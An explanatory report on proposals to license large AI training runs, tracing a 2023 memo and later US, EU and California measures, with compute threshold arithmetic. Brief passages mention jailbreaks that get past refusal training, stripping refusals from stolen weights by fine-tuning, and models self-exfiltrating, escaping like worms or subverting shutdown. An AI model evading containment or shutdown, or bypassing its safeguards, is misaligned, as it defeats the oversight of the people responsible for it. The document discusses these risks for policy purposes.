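# Licensing large AI training runs before they begin: conditions against weapons help and self-replicating escape

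## The 2023 proposal and the terms needed to read it

A training licence is permission that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) would have to get from a government before starting a very large training run, the computation that produces a new AI model. The government could attach conditions to the licence, refuse it or withdraw it. The licence would govern whether and how a company may make a model, unlike the many AI rules that cover how people use a finished one.

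*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, a short memo for United States policymakers, contains an early version of the idea. The memo is unsigned and undated, but it probably dates from the spring of 2023, because it cites a paper from that April and describes LLaMa, which Meta announced that February, as Meta's latest powerful model. It would require companies to show, before a large training run, that they will use methods to make the resulting model less likely to help with nuclear, biological or cyber weapons and less likely to spread by itself from computer to computer. Most of the difficulties with this requirement come from how developers make models.

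### How developers make a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a very large set of connected equations. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights ("parameters" in the memo). The weights start out random, and the model can do nothing useful. Pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of a training run, adjusts them. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Repeating this over a large share of the public internet produces a model that can summarise, translate, write code and answer questions about chemistry, since the training text includes chemistry.

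Developers do not choose those abilities one by one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) is a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, two dozen contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They observed that overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computation and data, while particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these gains really are. Either way, neither a developer starting a run in 2023 nor an official deciding beforehand whether to license it could have listed everything the model would be able to do by the end.

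A frontier run can take several months, and developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, to track progress. Post-training follows pre-training and shapes the model's behaviour and skill. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described how OpenAI, the company he heads, post-trained GPT-4. People gave feedback on the model's answers, and further training moved the weights towards the kind of answer they preferred. OpenAI also trained the model to try to refuse harmful requests, then spent more than six months testing and improving it before releasing it to the public.

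Training produces a set of files that hold the model's weights. According to the memo, a few dozen models had over 100 billion parameters, and each took up several hundred gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the most advanced models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to create. Running one costs vastly less, and copying one costs next to nothing. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMa model only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, said that Meta had been unable to remove the model from the internet, according to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023).

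Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. A company can avoid handing out copies by running the model on its own computers and sending users only the answers, as with ChatGPT. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

### Why a refusal leaves the knowledge in place

Two common protections against misuse, refusal training and output filters, act on a model's output. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. An output filter is separate software that checks the model's answers, and often the requests too, and blocks or flags any that break the developer's rules. OpenAI combined refusals with automated detection and human review of suspicious use.

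Neither protection removes the knowledge of chemistry or software flaws that the model gained in pre-training. Refusal training changes how the model answers the kinds of request it has learned to decline. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to "jailbreaks", prompts worded to make the model do what its developer trained it not to do. Such prompts could not recover the knowledge if refusal training had removed it. A filter is separate from the weights, so it does not change what the model knows, and a thief can run the stolen copy without it. The thief can also fine-tune the copy, which means training it a little more on selected examples. According to the memo, a malicious actor could fine-tune a model for a dangerous purpose with a small amount of extra computation.

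Altman told the Senate that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI disallows. The figure is OpenAI's own and describes a model with its refusals intact. It is limited evidence that the model would keep refusing someone who reworded a request fifty times, and no evidence that it would still refuse after someone who held the weights retrained it.

Data filtering happens earlier, when the developer removes documents from the data before training. By 2023, OpenAI, a leading company, had already influenced what a model learns in this way by reducing the amount of erotic text in its pre-training data, though that subject is far less dangerous than pathogens.

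### Three licences, each resting on another

The memo proposes a licence at each of three stages: AI Hardware, AI Creation and AI Proliferation. The hardware licence would apply to anyone who gathers a critical mass of specialised AI chips, for example more than 1,000. The holder would need sufficient cybersecurity and would have to report any use of the chips for a large training run. The creation licence covers training itself, and a developer would need it for any run above a set amount of computation (10^27 "bit operations" is the example given). The proliferation licence would come after training and before dissemination. Its terms would be stricter for a company that publishes the weights than for one that only lets users interact with the model, because publishing lets others modify the model permanently, while a company that keeps the weights can still correct the model later.

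The argument for having all three is that the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Anyone can upload a file anonymously, so officials could hardly enforce a proliferation licence unless they already knew who had made a powerful model, which requires oversight of creation. But a training run can't be seen from outside the building, so officials would not know where to look unless they knew where the chips were. Chips are the part of the process that a government can most easily count. They are physical objects, in 2023 they came from a few product lines, and a developer needed thousands of them close together on fast connections. Training data can't be tracked in the same way, because most of it is public and all of it can be copied. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, Muehlhauser proposed the same pair of licences for chip clusters and frontier models, and likewise warned that undeclared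 computing power could make the other controls moot.

Hardware oversight would not be enough alone, because the danger lies in what people do with the chips. A creation licence would not be enough either, because reviewers judging new kinds of AI will sometimes be wrong, so someone has to examine the finished model. A legislature could still combine the stages because, as Lawfare has pointed out, one licence granted before development begins could set conditions for both training and deployment. Separate licences make some sense if the chip owner and the developer are different companies, as they often are when a developer rents its computing.

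The memo concedes two weaknesses in the scheme. A determined developer might train a model in segments, each below the threshold. And a person who acquires a powerful model can fine-tune it for weapons work with too little hardware to show up in a chip register; the memo calls a licence for such modifications "unenforceable". *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* goes further, arguing that malicious actors would ignore the requirement, and that as training at a given level of ability gets cheaper, regulators would need ever more intrusive surveillance to detect it. Costs do tend to fall in this way. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, modelled how cheaper reproduction steadily gives more actors a reason to acquire a capability once someone has demonstrated it at the frontier.

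This objection is strongest against the hardware licence, on which the rest of the scheme depends. The memo replies that thresholds must change as chips and algorithms improve. This partly concedes the critics' point, since a lower threshold covers more owners of computers. The scheme could still be useful, because the first developer to reach a dangerous ability would probably need a very large run, which a licence could govern. After that, the licence seems more likely to delay the spread of the ability than to prevent it. The memo claims little more than this, comparing the scheme to the nuclear nonproliferation regime, an imperfect but real constraint.

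The memo recommends pursuing three legal routes at once and estimates that full implementation would take about two years. First, the government could make compliance a condition of federal contracts and grants, and extend it to the customers of funded companies. A cloud provider selling to the Department of Defense, for example, would have to pass the rules on to the AI developers who rent its machines. Second, the government could stretch existing statutes on defence information, nuclear secrets and exports. Third, Congress could create new powers with criminal penalties. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal survey that uses the same three labels, concludes that existing powers would not be enough and that a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

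### The creation licence, clause by clause

The core of the creation licence is a certification that the training "will use appropriate methods to reduce the chance" that the model generates classified nuclear weapons information, designs bioweapons or cyberweapons, or escapes "as a computer worm". The phrase "will use" means that an official would be judging a plan, since the model does not yet exist.

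The memo does not name any "appropriate methods". It does describe how reviewers in 2023 tried to provoke bad behaviour from a model as it stood, with added tools such as internet access, or after fine-tuning for a dangerous purpose. These tests all need a model to examine, and they detect a danger without reducing it. The memo itself notes that finding problems is different from fixing them. So it requires developers to lower a risk through training, but the only techniques it describes measure that risk in a model that has already been trained. Perhaps the gap is deliberate, because the memo also recommends adaptable requirements that let developers invent their own ways of achieving safety. Regulators in other fields do leave the means to industry, but they have to state the result they require.

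The phrase "reduce the chance" specifies neither the size of the reduction nor a baseline to measure it from. A developer could technically comply by deleting one virology paper from a training set of billions of documents. Anderljung and colleagues give regulators a baseline, but not an amount. They consider a capability dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm over what people could do without it, so a model that repeats what any library holds adds little risk.

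The weapons clauses also differ in kind. The nuclear one depends on a legal category, "Restricted Data", which under the Atomic Energy Act covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Such data is secret until the government declassifies it, no matter who produced it. LawAI notes that an advanced model might infer such data from public sources. In its survey, LawAI considers whether the Department of Energy could build a licensing system on the Act and finds this somewhat unlikely. A court might treat the system as a prior restraint on speech, and it could be hard to show in advance that a developer had "reason to believe" that someone would use the model to injure the United States. A company without access to classified material also cannot easily tell whether a model's answer matches it, though the memo's proposal does include government weapons experts in the reviews.

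For biological and cyber weapons, the sentence uses the verb "design". Read literally, this would not cover helping someone obtain materials or correct a failed experiment. The sentence does not mention chemical weapons, even though the memo opens with a warning that recent AIs can automate their synthesis.

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. The escape clause covers harm from the model's own actions, which could happen before any customer uses the model. According to the memo, this could "eventually" happen, and AIs could already perform some of the necessary steps. OpenAI had allowed the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, to run what Altman called a preliminary evaluation of GPT-4's ability to carry out certain autonomous actions.

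The memo's technical appendix also requires adequate cybersecurity and "sandboxing" until the safety and security checks are complete, though "adequate" is again undefined. Sandboxing, a form of containment, means running a model in a closed environment that limits what it can reach. The condition covers theft by outsiders and leaks by insiders as well as escape. It is the easiest part of the licence to inspect in advance, because the buildings, networks and access rules can exist before the run starts.

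After training, the model would undergo a "timely, independent evaluation" to certify that it met the requirements, and a pass would earn the proliferation licence. The memo does not set out what happens to a model that fails. For that case, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a developer who cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence should not deploy the model, should guard it against theft and should consider deleting it. Without such a rule, a failed model could stay on the developer's servers, where employees might use it and thieves might try to steal it.

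The memo proposes that a single agency do the tracking and licensing, to concentrate expertise, but it does not name the agency. It also does not identify the independent evaluators, specify how confident they would need to be, or provide a way for developers to appeal.

### What others asked Congress for in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a text of the hearing the same day. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a licence from a commission. Altman agreed that AI tools should need a licence too. Asked for specific reforms, he proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by independent experts. As an example, he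 suggested testing whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", as quoted in PBS's *Watch live*. A model self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights out of the developer's computers.

Altman's plan also addresses escape, as the memo does, but would apply its control later. A model would have to pass his tests before deployment, by which time a model able to copy itself out would already have had the chance. His threshold is also awkward for a training licence because it refers to capabilities, which a developer learns about during and after the run, whereas the amount of computation can be planned beforehand. His written testimony was weaker still, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for development and release, and registration need not involve anyone's permission.

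Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted even less than this. She argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. She opposed a new agency, though under questioning she allowed that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Altman's position had changed by May 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

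Anderljung and colleagues made that year's fullest argument for control at the development stage. They thought licensing only deployment might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can take a model, or insiders leak it, before deployment. Developers also use models internally and show them to paid testers before launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company may never release a model, instead using it privately to produce inventions that it sells. They also found precedents for approval at the research stage. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess security risks and accept inspections.

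Anderljung and colleagues' development licence is nonetheless milder than the memo's. It might require security against theft, registers of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. None of these measures would oblige a developer to change what the model learns. They also suggested assessments at checkpoints during training, in case a dangerous ability emerges early and someone steals the model or further training strengthens the ability. They wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and could be an excessive burden on the systems of 2023. They worried that rules might become fixed too early, that regulators might lack the expertise to resist the companies they oversee, and that compliance costs might entrench the largest developers. The memo, by contrast, called for immediate action and described the need for licences as an incentive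 to innovate.

In September 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND, who had earlier worked on technology policy at the White House, testified before another Senate subcommittee. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) asked for an independent assessment of frontier models, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. It would include a risk assessment before training, safety evaluations and adversarial tests at regular intervals during training, and a rigorous review before deployment. The government could hold back a model that was not safe enough. One of his sentences, on AI hastening the design and proliferation of weapons, matches the memo almost word for word. This suggests a shared source or borrowing, but does not establish who wrote the memo.

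Alstott's most useful addition is testing during training. The memo proposes a decision before the run and an evaluation after it, with only containment in between. With tests at intervals, an official who accepted a plan without knowing its result could learn something while there was still time to stop the run. Alstott also argued that developers would save money by catching problems early. With these tests, part of the judgement would come after the licence was issued, so a regulator would need the power to suspend a run, which the memo does not spell out.

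A legislator who wanted to turn the memo into a statute would have to specify which training runs are large enough to need permission, and whether fine-tuning somebody else's model counts as one. The statute would need a measure of how much help, beyond what a search engine and a textbook already give, makes a model a weapons risk. It would also need methods that reduce this help by changing what the model knows, since refusals do not change that. It would have to define "escape" in a way that testers can apply to a model that completes some of the steps but fails at others. An inspector can examine a sandbox or a data-filtering plan before a run begins but cannot test the model until it exists, and it is unclear how much of the creation licence an official could check before training ends.

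## How a training licence differs from notification, release approval and a pause

Most of the AI laws and bills of 2023 to 2026 either ask a developer for information about a training run or regulate the resulting model. Very few would let an official stop the run from starting, which is the purpose of a training licence. The difference is easy to miss because rules of every kind use words like "registration", "authorisation" and "approval".

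### Four features of a licence

A rule counts as a training licence only if it forbids a training run until the government permits it, requires the developer to apply, and lets the government attach conditions and refuse or revoke permission.

If the government can't refuse a training run, the rule is only a notification requirement. The developer tells the government about the run, perhaps in great detail, and then goes ahead. If the government doesn't respond, the run can start under a notification rule but not under a licensing rule. A licensing rule makes the developer persuade the government first, whereas under a notification rule the government has to find some other law that lets it object.

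Some arrangements fall between notification and licensing. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. Officials get time to study the deal but have to go to court to block it. A similar rule for AI would let officials read a training plan before the run began, though they would still bear the burden of proof.

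Release approval can have all four features of a licence, but it governs deployment. A developer without approval may still train the model and use it inside the company, but may not offer it to the public or publish the weights. A pause forbids training, and no developer can apply for an exception. All developers have to stop, and can resume when a date passes or some event occurs, regardless of how good their safety plans are.

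Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a commercial reactor and an operating licence before it runs one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now issues both, cannot license a reactor that it thinks would endanger public health and safety. It can revoke a licence if the holder gave false information or broke its terms.

The construction permit is the closer model for a training licence, because the Commission can grant it while safety questions remain open. Its rules allow this if the applicant describes the main design, identifies the safety features that still need research and sets out a programme for that research. The Commission must also have reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve the open questions before construction ends. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1961, after trade unions challenged the permit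 for an experimental reactor near Detroit. The majority reasoned that the company was building at its own risk, since the government could still refuse to let the reactor operate. Justice William Douglas dissented because he doubted that officials would feel as free to refuse once the company had spent millions. Officials licensing AI would face the same pressure from a developer that had just paid for a frontier training run.

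Since 1989 the Commission has also offered a combined licence, which it issues before construction. It lists the inspections and tests the plant must pass before anyone loads fuel, and the results that count as a pass. The 2023 memo's certification has no comparable list, and a drafter could borrow the idea.

One important difference between a training licence and a reactor construction permit is that a model can become dangerous while it is still in training. A half-built reactor contains no fuel, so a construction permit authorises very little nuclear danger.

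### Notices of planned runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, covered similar subjects to the memo. It told the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report ongoing and planned training, its physical and digital security, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected.

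It also had to report the results of adversarial tests. The order named several dangers to test for, among them help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication. In September 2024 the department proposed to collect reports every quarter that would include plans for the following six months.

An official could thus have learned of a run well before it began, but the order required no approval or waiting period. A company could have described a run that officials thought reckless and started it the next day. The order relied on the government's power under the Defense Production Act to gather information from industry, so the government would have needed other legal authority to forbid a run. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

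The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also relies on notification. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, a developer can know before training ends that a model will cross this threshold. Because companies reserve computing power long in advance, a notice may even arrive before a run begins. But the developer may start the run before giving notice, and the Commission does not have to reply.

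A developer may argue that its model is an exception despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the Act's heavier duties apply, and the developer must evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

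These powers are much stronger than anything in Biden's order, and a company that wants European customers has good reason to consider them before training. But they apply only to models supplied to Europe. A Californian company could train a model that the Commission would never accept, keep it off the European market and use it at home.

### California's determination without a regulator

California's Senate Bill 1047, as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, regulated the start of a training run by requiring developers to decide beforehand whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and for changes that others might make after training. The hazardous capabilities included help with chemical,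 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons capable of mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage.

A developer could make the determination by comparison if the planned model would perform no better than an existing model known to lack hazardous capabilities. This is a sensible way to clear routine runs, but it does not work for a model that its developer expects to surpass all earlier ones, which is where a licence matters most.

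A developer that could not make the determination could still train, under stricter duties. It needed protection against theft, the ability to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol, and it could not train if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer itself applied this legal limit on starting a run. The draft created a new state office to receive the developer's certifications, made under penalty of perjury, but gave the office no power to refuse a run.

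Amendments removed the determination. The version the legislature passed in August 2024 covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, a developer had to have cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place. After training, it had to assess the model and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's Attorney General could sue over violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

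A year later Newsom signed its successor, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. None of these duties depends on the start of a particular run, unlike the judgement before training that California's earlier bill had proposed 19 months before.

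### Federal testing and registration

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, focuses on the finished model. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and no developer could deploy an advanced AI system without taking part. A developer that stayed out of the programme or broke the deployment rule would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills.

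The ban on deployment applies only to developers who have not joined the programme and handed over what the Secretary of Energy asks for, which can include the code, the training data and the weights. The department would test the model and write a formal report on its risks, but nothing in the bill makes deployment depend on what the report finds. This differs from release approval because a developer could still release a model that did badly on every test.

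One part of S. 2938 applies before deployment. The bill defines a developer to include someone who takes steps to start a training run, and every developer must supply information on request. The department could therefore ask about the data and methods for a run that was still in progress, or perhaps only in preparation. Officials would then have much of the information they would need to judge a licence application, but no power to act on it. The bill leaves the decision about licensing for later, requiring the Secretary to send Congress a plan within 360 days of enactment that recommends standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", along with proposals for monitoring AI hardware.

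The U.S. House of Representatives has a more elaborate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. It includes a sentence that reads like a training licence. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file with the Department of Commerce. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by its developer.

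The statement the bill requires lists the company's business names, addresses, principal owners and three contacts, but nothing about the planned model, the data or the safeguards. The bill gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete statement. A company that ignored the requirement would pay $10,000 a day, or about $1.8 million over a six-month run, which would be a small part of a frontier run's budget.

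The filing deadline is also loose. The duty covers a "large frontier developer", and a company can't become one until it has at least begun to train a frontier model. It then has 90 days to file. A new entrant could therefore start its first frontier run, and conceivably finish it, before it had to identify itself to the government.

The FRONTIER Act would create a genuine licence, but for auditors rather than training runs. An organisation that wants to verify developers' safety work would have to submit a plan of its methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that it is independent of the industry and that every part of its plan is adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if, for example, the auditor lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion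 in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed auditor, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate and recommend corrections.

Unlike the memo, the bill also sets a standard for precautions, which are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. An official could in principle apply the same test to a training plan. But the test is permissive, because a large enough expected benefit could justify a serious risk of mass death, and before training both the benefits and the risk would be forecasts.

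Other parts of the bill resemble California's Senate Bill 53. A large developer must publish a framework that covers how it decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally, but the framework need not cover how it decides whether to train one. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is present or impending, which suits an emergency power. Unlike a licence, an emergency power lets a developer proceed until the government finds a reason to stop it. Such a power can be valuable once a run has gone wrong, if somebody notices in time.

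The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, which don't require developers to get permission. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. This appears to be Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released but includes measures on national security risks, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The order binds federal agencies and leaves Congress free to legislate. In September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported.

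Export law has come nearer to licensing models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. An export licence has the four features, and a government that wants to restrain a company may find it convenient because the statute already exists. But it applies only when somebody moves the weights or gives foreigners access to them, so it would not have stopped a company from training and running a model in Texas.

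### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill in Congress that seems closest to a training licence is presented in its title as a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it as H.R. 10538 the next day. It combines a permanent prohibition on artificial superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would write rules for what comes after the pause. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

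The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure that the new department's secretary would adjust every year. The Standard reported that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. No developer could end it sooner by presenting a better plan, but a president who disliked the department could prolong it by leaving posts vacant. A literal ban on fine-tuning would also stop a company from retraining a model to correct a dangerous flaw, unless the bill makes an exception for repairs.

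Journalists describe the rules after the pause differently. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, mentions federal approval only for deployment, which would be release approval following a pause. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* says the department would license AI laboratories and authorise advanced development. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and the models would also need approval before deployment.

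Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department's rules would require firms to submit plans before development and to obtain final approval before public deployment. "Submit" could mean that the department may reject the plans or that it merely receives them. Sanders and Casar's own early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does little to clarify this, because it promises "clear rules and model review processes" for development and deployment without mentioning a permit.

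These accounts could all describe a bill with one decision before development and another before deployment, if the Associated Press left out the first. Tom's Guide also reports that companies could lose their authorisation to operate, which implies a power to revoke it. On balance, the coverage suggests that the bill requires permission before development, but does not establish this, because the accounts paraphrase the bill and do not quote the deciding clause. If that clause forbids development without authorisation and lets the department refuse, H.R. 10538 contains both a training licence and release approval, much like the nuclear pair. If a company need only file its plan, the bill combines notification before training with approval afterwards.

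An authorisation to develop AI might cover a whole company, whereas the memo proposed a licence for each large training run. The News International refers to licensing laboratories, and Tom's Guide to a company's authorisation to operate. With a company permit, officials could judge the company's staff, security and record, and it might then train several models without asking again. Under the memo's proposal, officials would judge the methods for each large run. A pharmaceutical company needs approval for its factory and for each drug. A statute on AI could likewise require approval for both the company and each run, but it would have to do so explicitly.

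Casar also highlighted the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reported that these include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The memo's licence would require a developer to reduce the chance of such abilities, whereas the ban would make a model that had them unlawful even if the developer took every precaution. A company could conceivably have permission for a training run and still end up with a prohibited system.

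The sponsors seem to have expected discoveries of this kind. According to their summary, the department would monitor models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. The bill's heaviest penalties also depend on fault. Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. A developer who had followed an approved plan would have a reasonable defence against a charge of recklessness, but might not be entitled to keep the model.

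Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' announcement, republished in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives this some support. It says existing models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions, create never-before-seen viruses and automate research into smarter AI. Whether a given model meets the legal definition would depend on how much uplift or deception the bill requires, not on the announcement. If the threshold is low, the ban would leave the department with few advanced models to authorise.

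### After the November elections

Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions of the bill were still in committee after the November 2026 elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers. The House version was before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate version was before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, urged the party to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1".

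Any bill, including S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, lapses if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The new majority would then need a sponsor to introduce it again, possibly with different wording. Trump could veto the new version, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A majority that large is hard to imagine before the next presidential election, since it is unclear, according to The News International, whether more moderate members would endorse the superintelligence bill at all.

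| Instrument | Trigger | Duty before training | Power to refuse | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Report planned runs and their security | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold; no wait | None over training; can restrict or withdraw a model from the market | In force; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 |
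| California SB 1047, as introduced | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Decide whether a safety determination is possible; otherwise adopt safeguards | None; the developer decides | Replaced by later amendments |
| California SB 1047, as passed | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability and safety protocol | None; Attorney General can sue | Vetoed September 2024 |
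| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | None tied to a particular run | None | In force since January 2026 |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations | Supply information on request | None based on test results; bars deployment by developers outside the programme | Lapses 3 January 2027 unless enacted |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary participation | None | None | Issued June 2026 |
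| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending tests | Company disclosure statement, with 90 days' grace for new entrants | None over a complete statement | Lapses 3 January 2027 unless enacted |
| White House accord | Signature by the company | None | None | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |
| H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 | At least 10^25 operations | No training during the pause; afterwards a plan or an authorisation, depending on the account | Over deployment; probably also over development | In committee after the November elections; lapse 3 January 2027 unless enacted |

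## Which training runs would need a licence

A training licence needs a trigger that a developer and an official can both apply before the run starts. Most laws and bills on frontier AI use the amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A developer knows roughly how much computation a run will use because it has to decide beforehand how many chips to reserve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts this decision at about three to four weeks before training begins.

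Training computation is also a rough guide to a model's ability, though Erben and colleagues found it much less reliable for performance on any single task than for text prediction in general. A threshold can therefore identify runs that deserve scrutiny, but it can't show that a particular run will produce a model that helps with weapons. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses computation only to identify runs for scrutiny, and uses capability tests to trigger further safety measures.

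### Counting the operations in a planned run

The number of operations in pre-training is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training algorithm performs about four more to work out how to change the weights. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models.

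Suppose a developer plans to train a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of data. The run would take 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters.

The number of parameters would be a poor trigger by itself. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer used about eleven times as much data.

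An official can check the figure by a second method, which multiplies the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the run and the share of the top speed that the chips achieve in practice. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would finish the example run in about 35 days. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that their results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so they recommended that developers report both. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

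Outsiders have a harder time estimating a run's compute. Training GPT-4 reportedly took about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Erben and colleagues say large runs usually last two to four months, with chips working at 20% to 60% of their top speed. Those ranges put GPT-4 between about 8 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too wide to show whether it crossed the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The developer has the exact figures, so a licensing law would have to make it disclose them.

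### The memo's line and the lines in law

The 2023 memo *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* sets its threshold at 10^27 "bit operations" but does not define the term. American export controls of the time measured chips by multiplying their operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The memo may use a similar measure. If so, a 16-bit operation counts as 16 bit operations, and the threshold is about 6 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision, or 1.25 × 10^26 at 8-bit precision.

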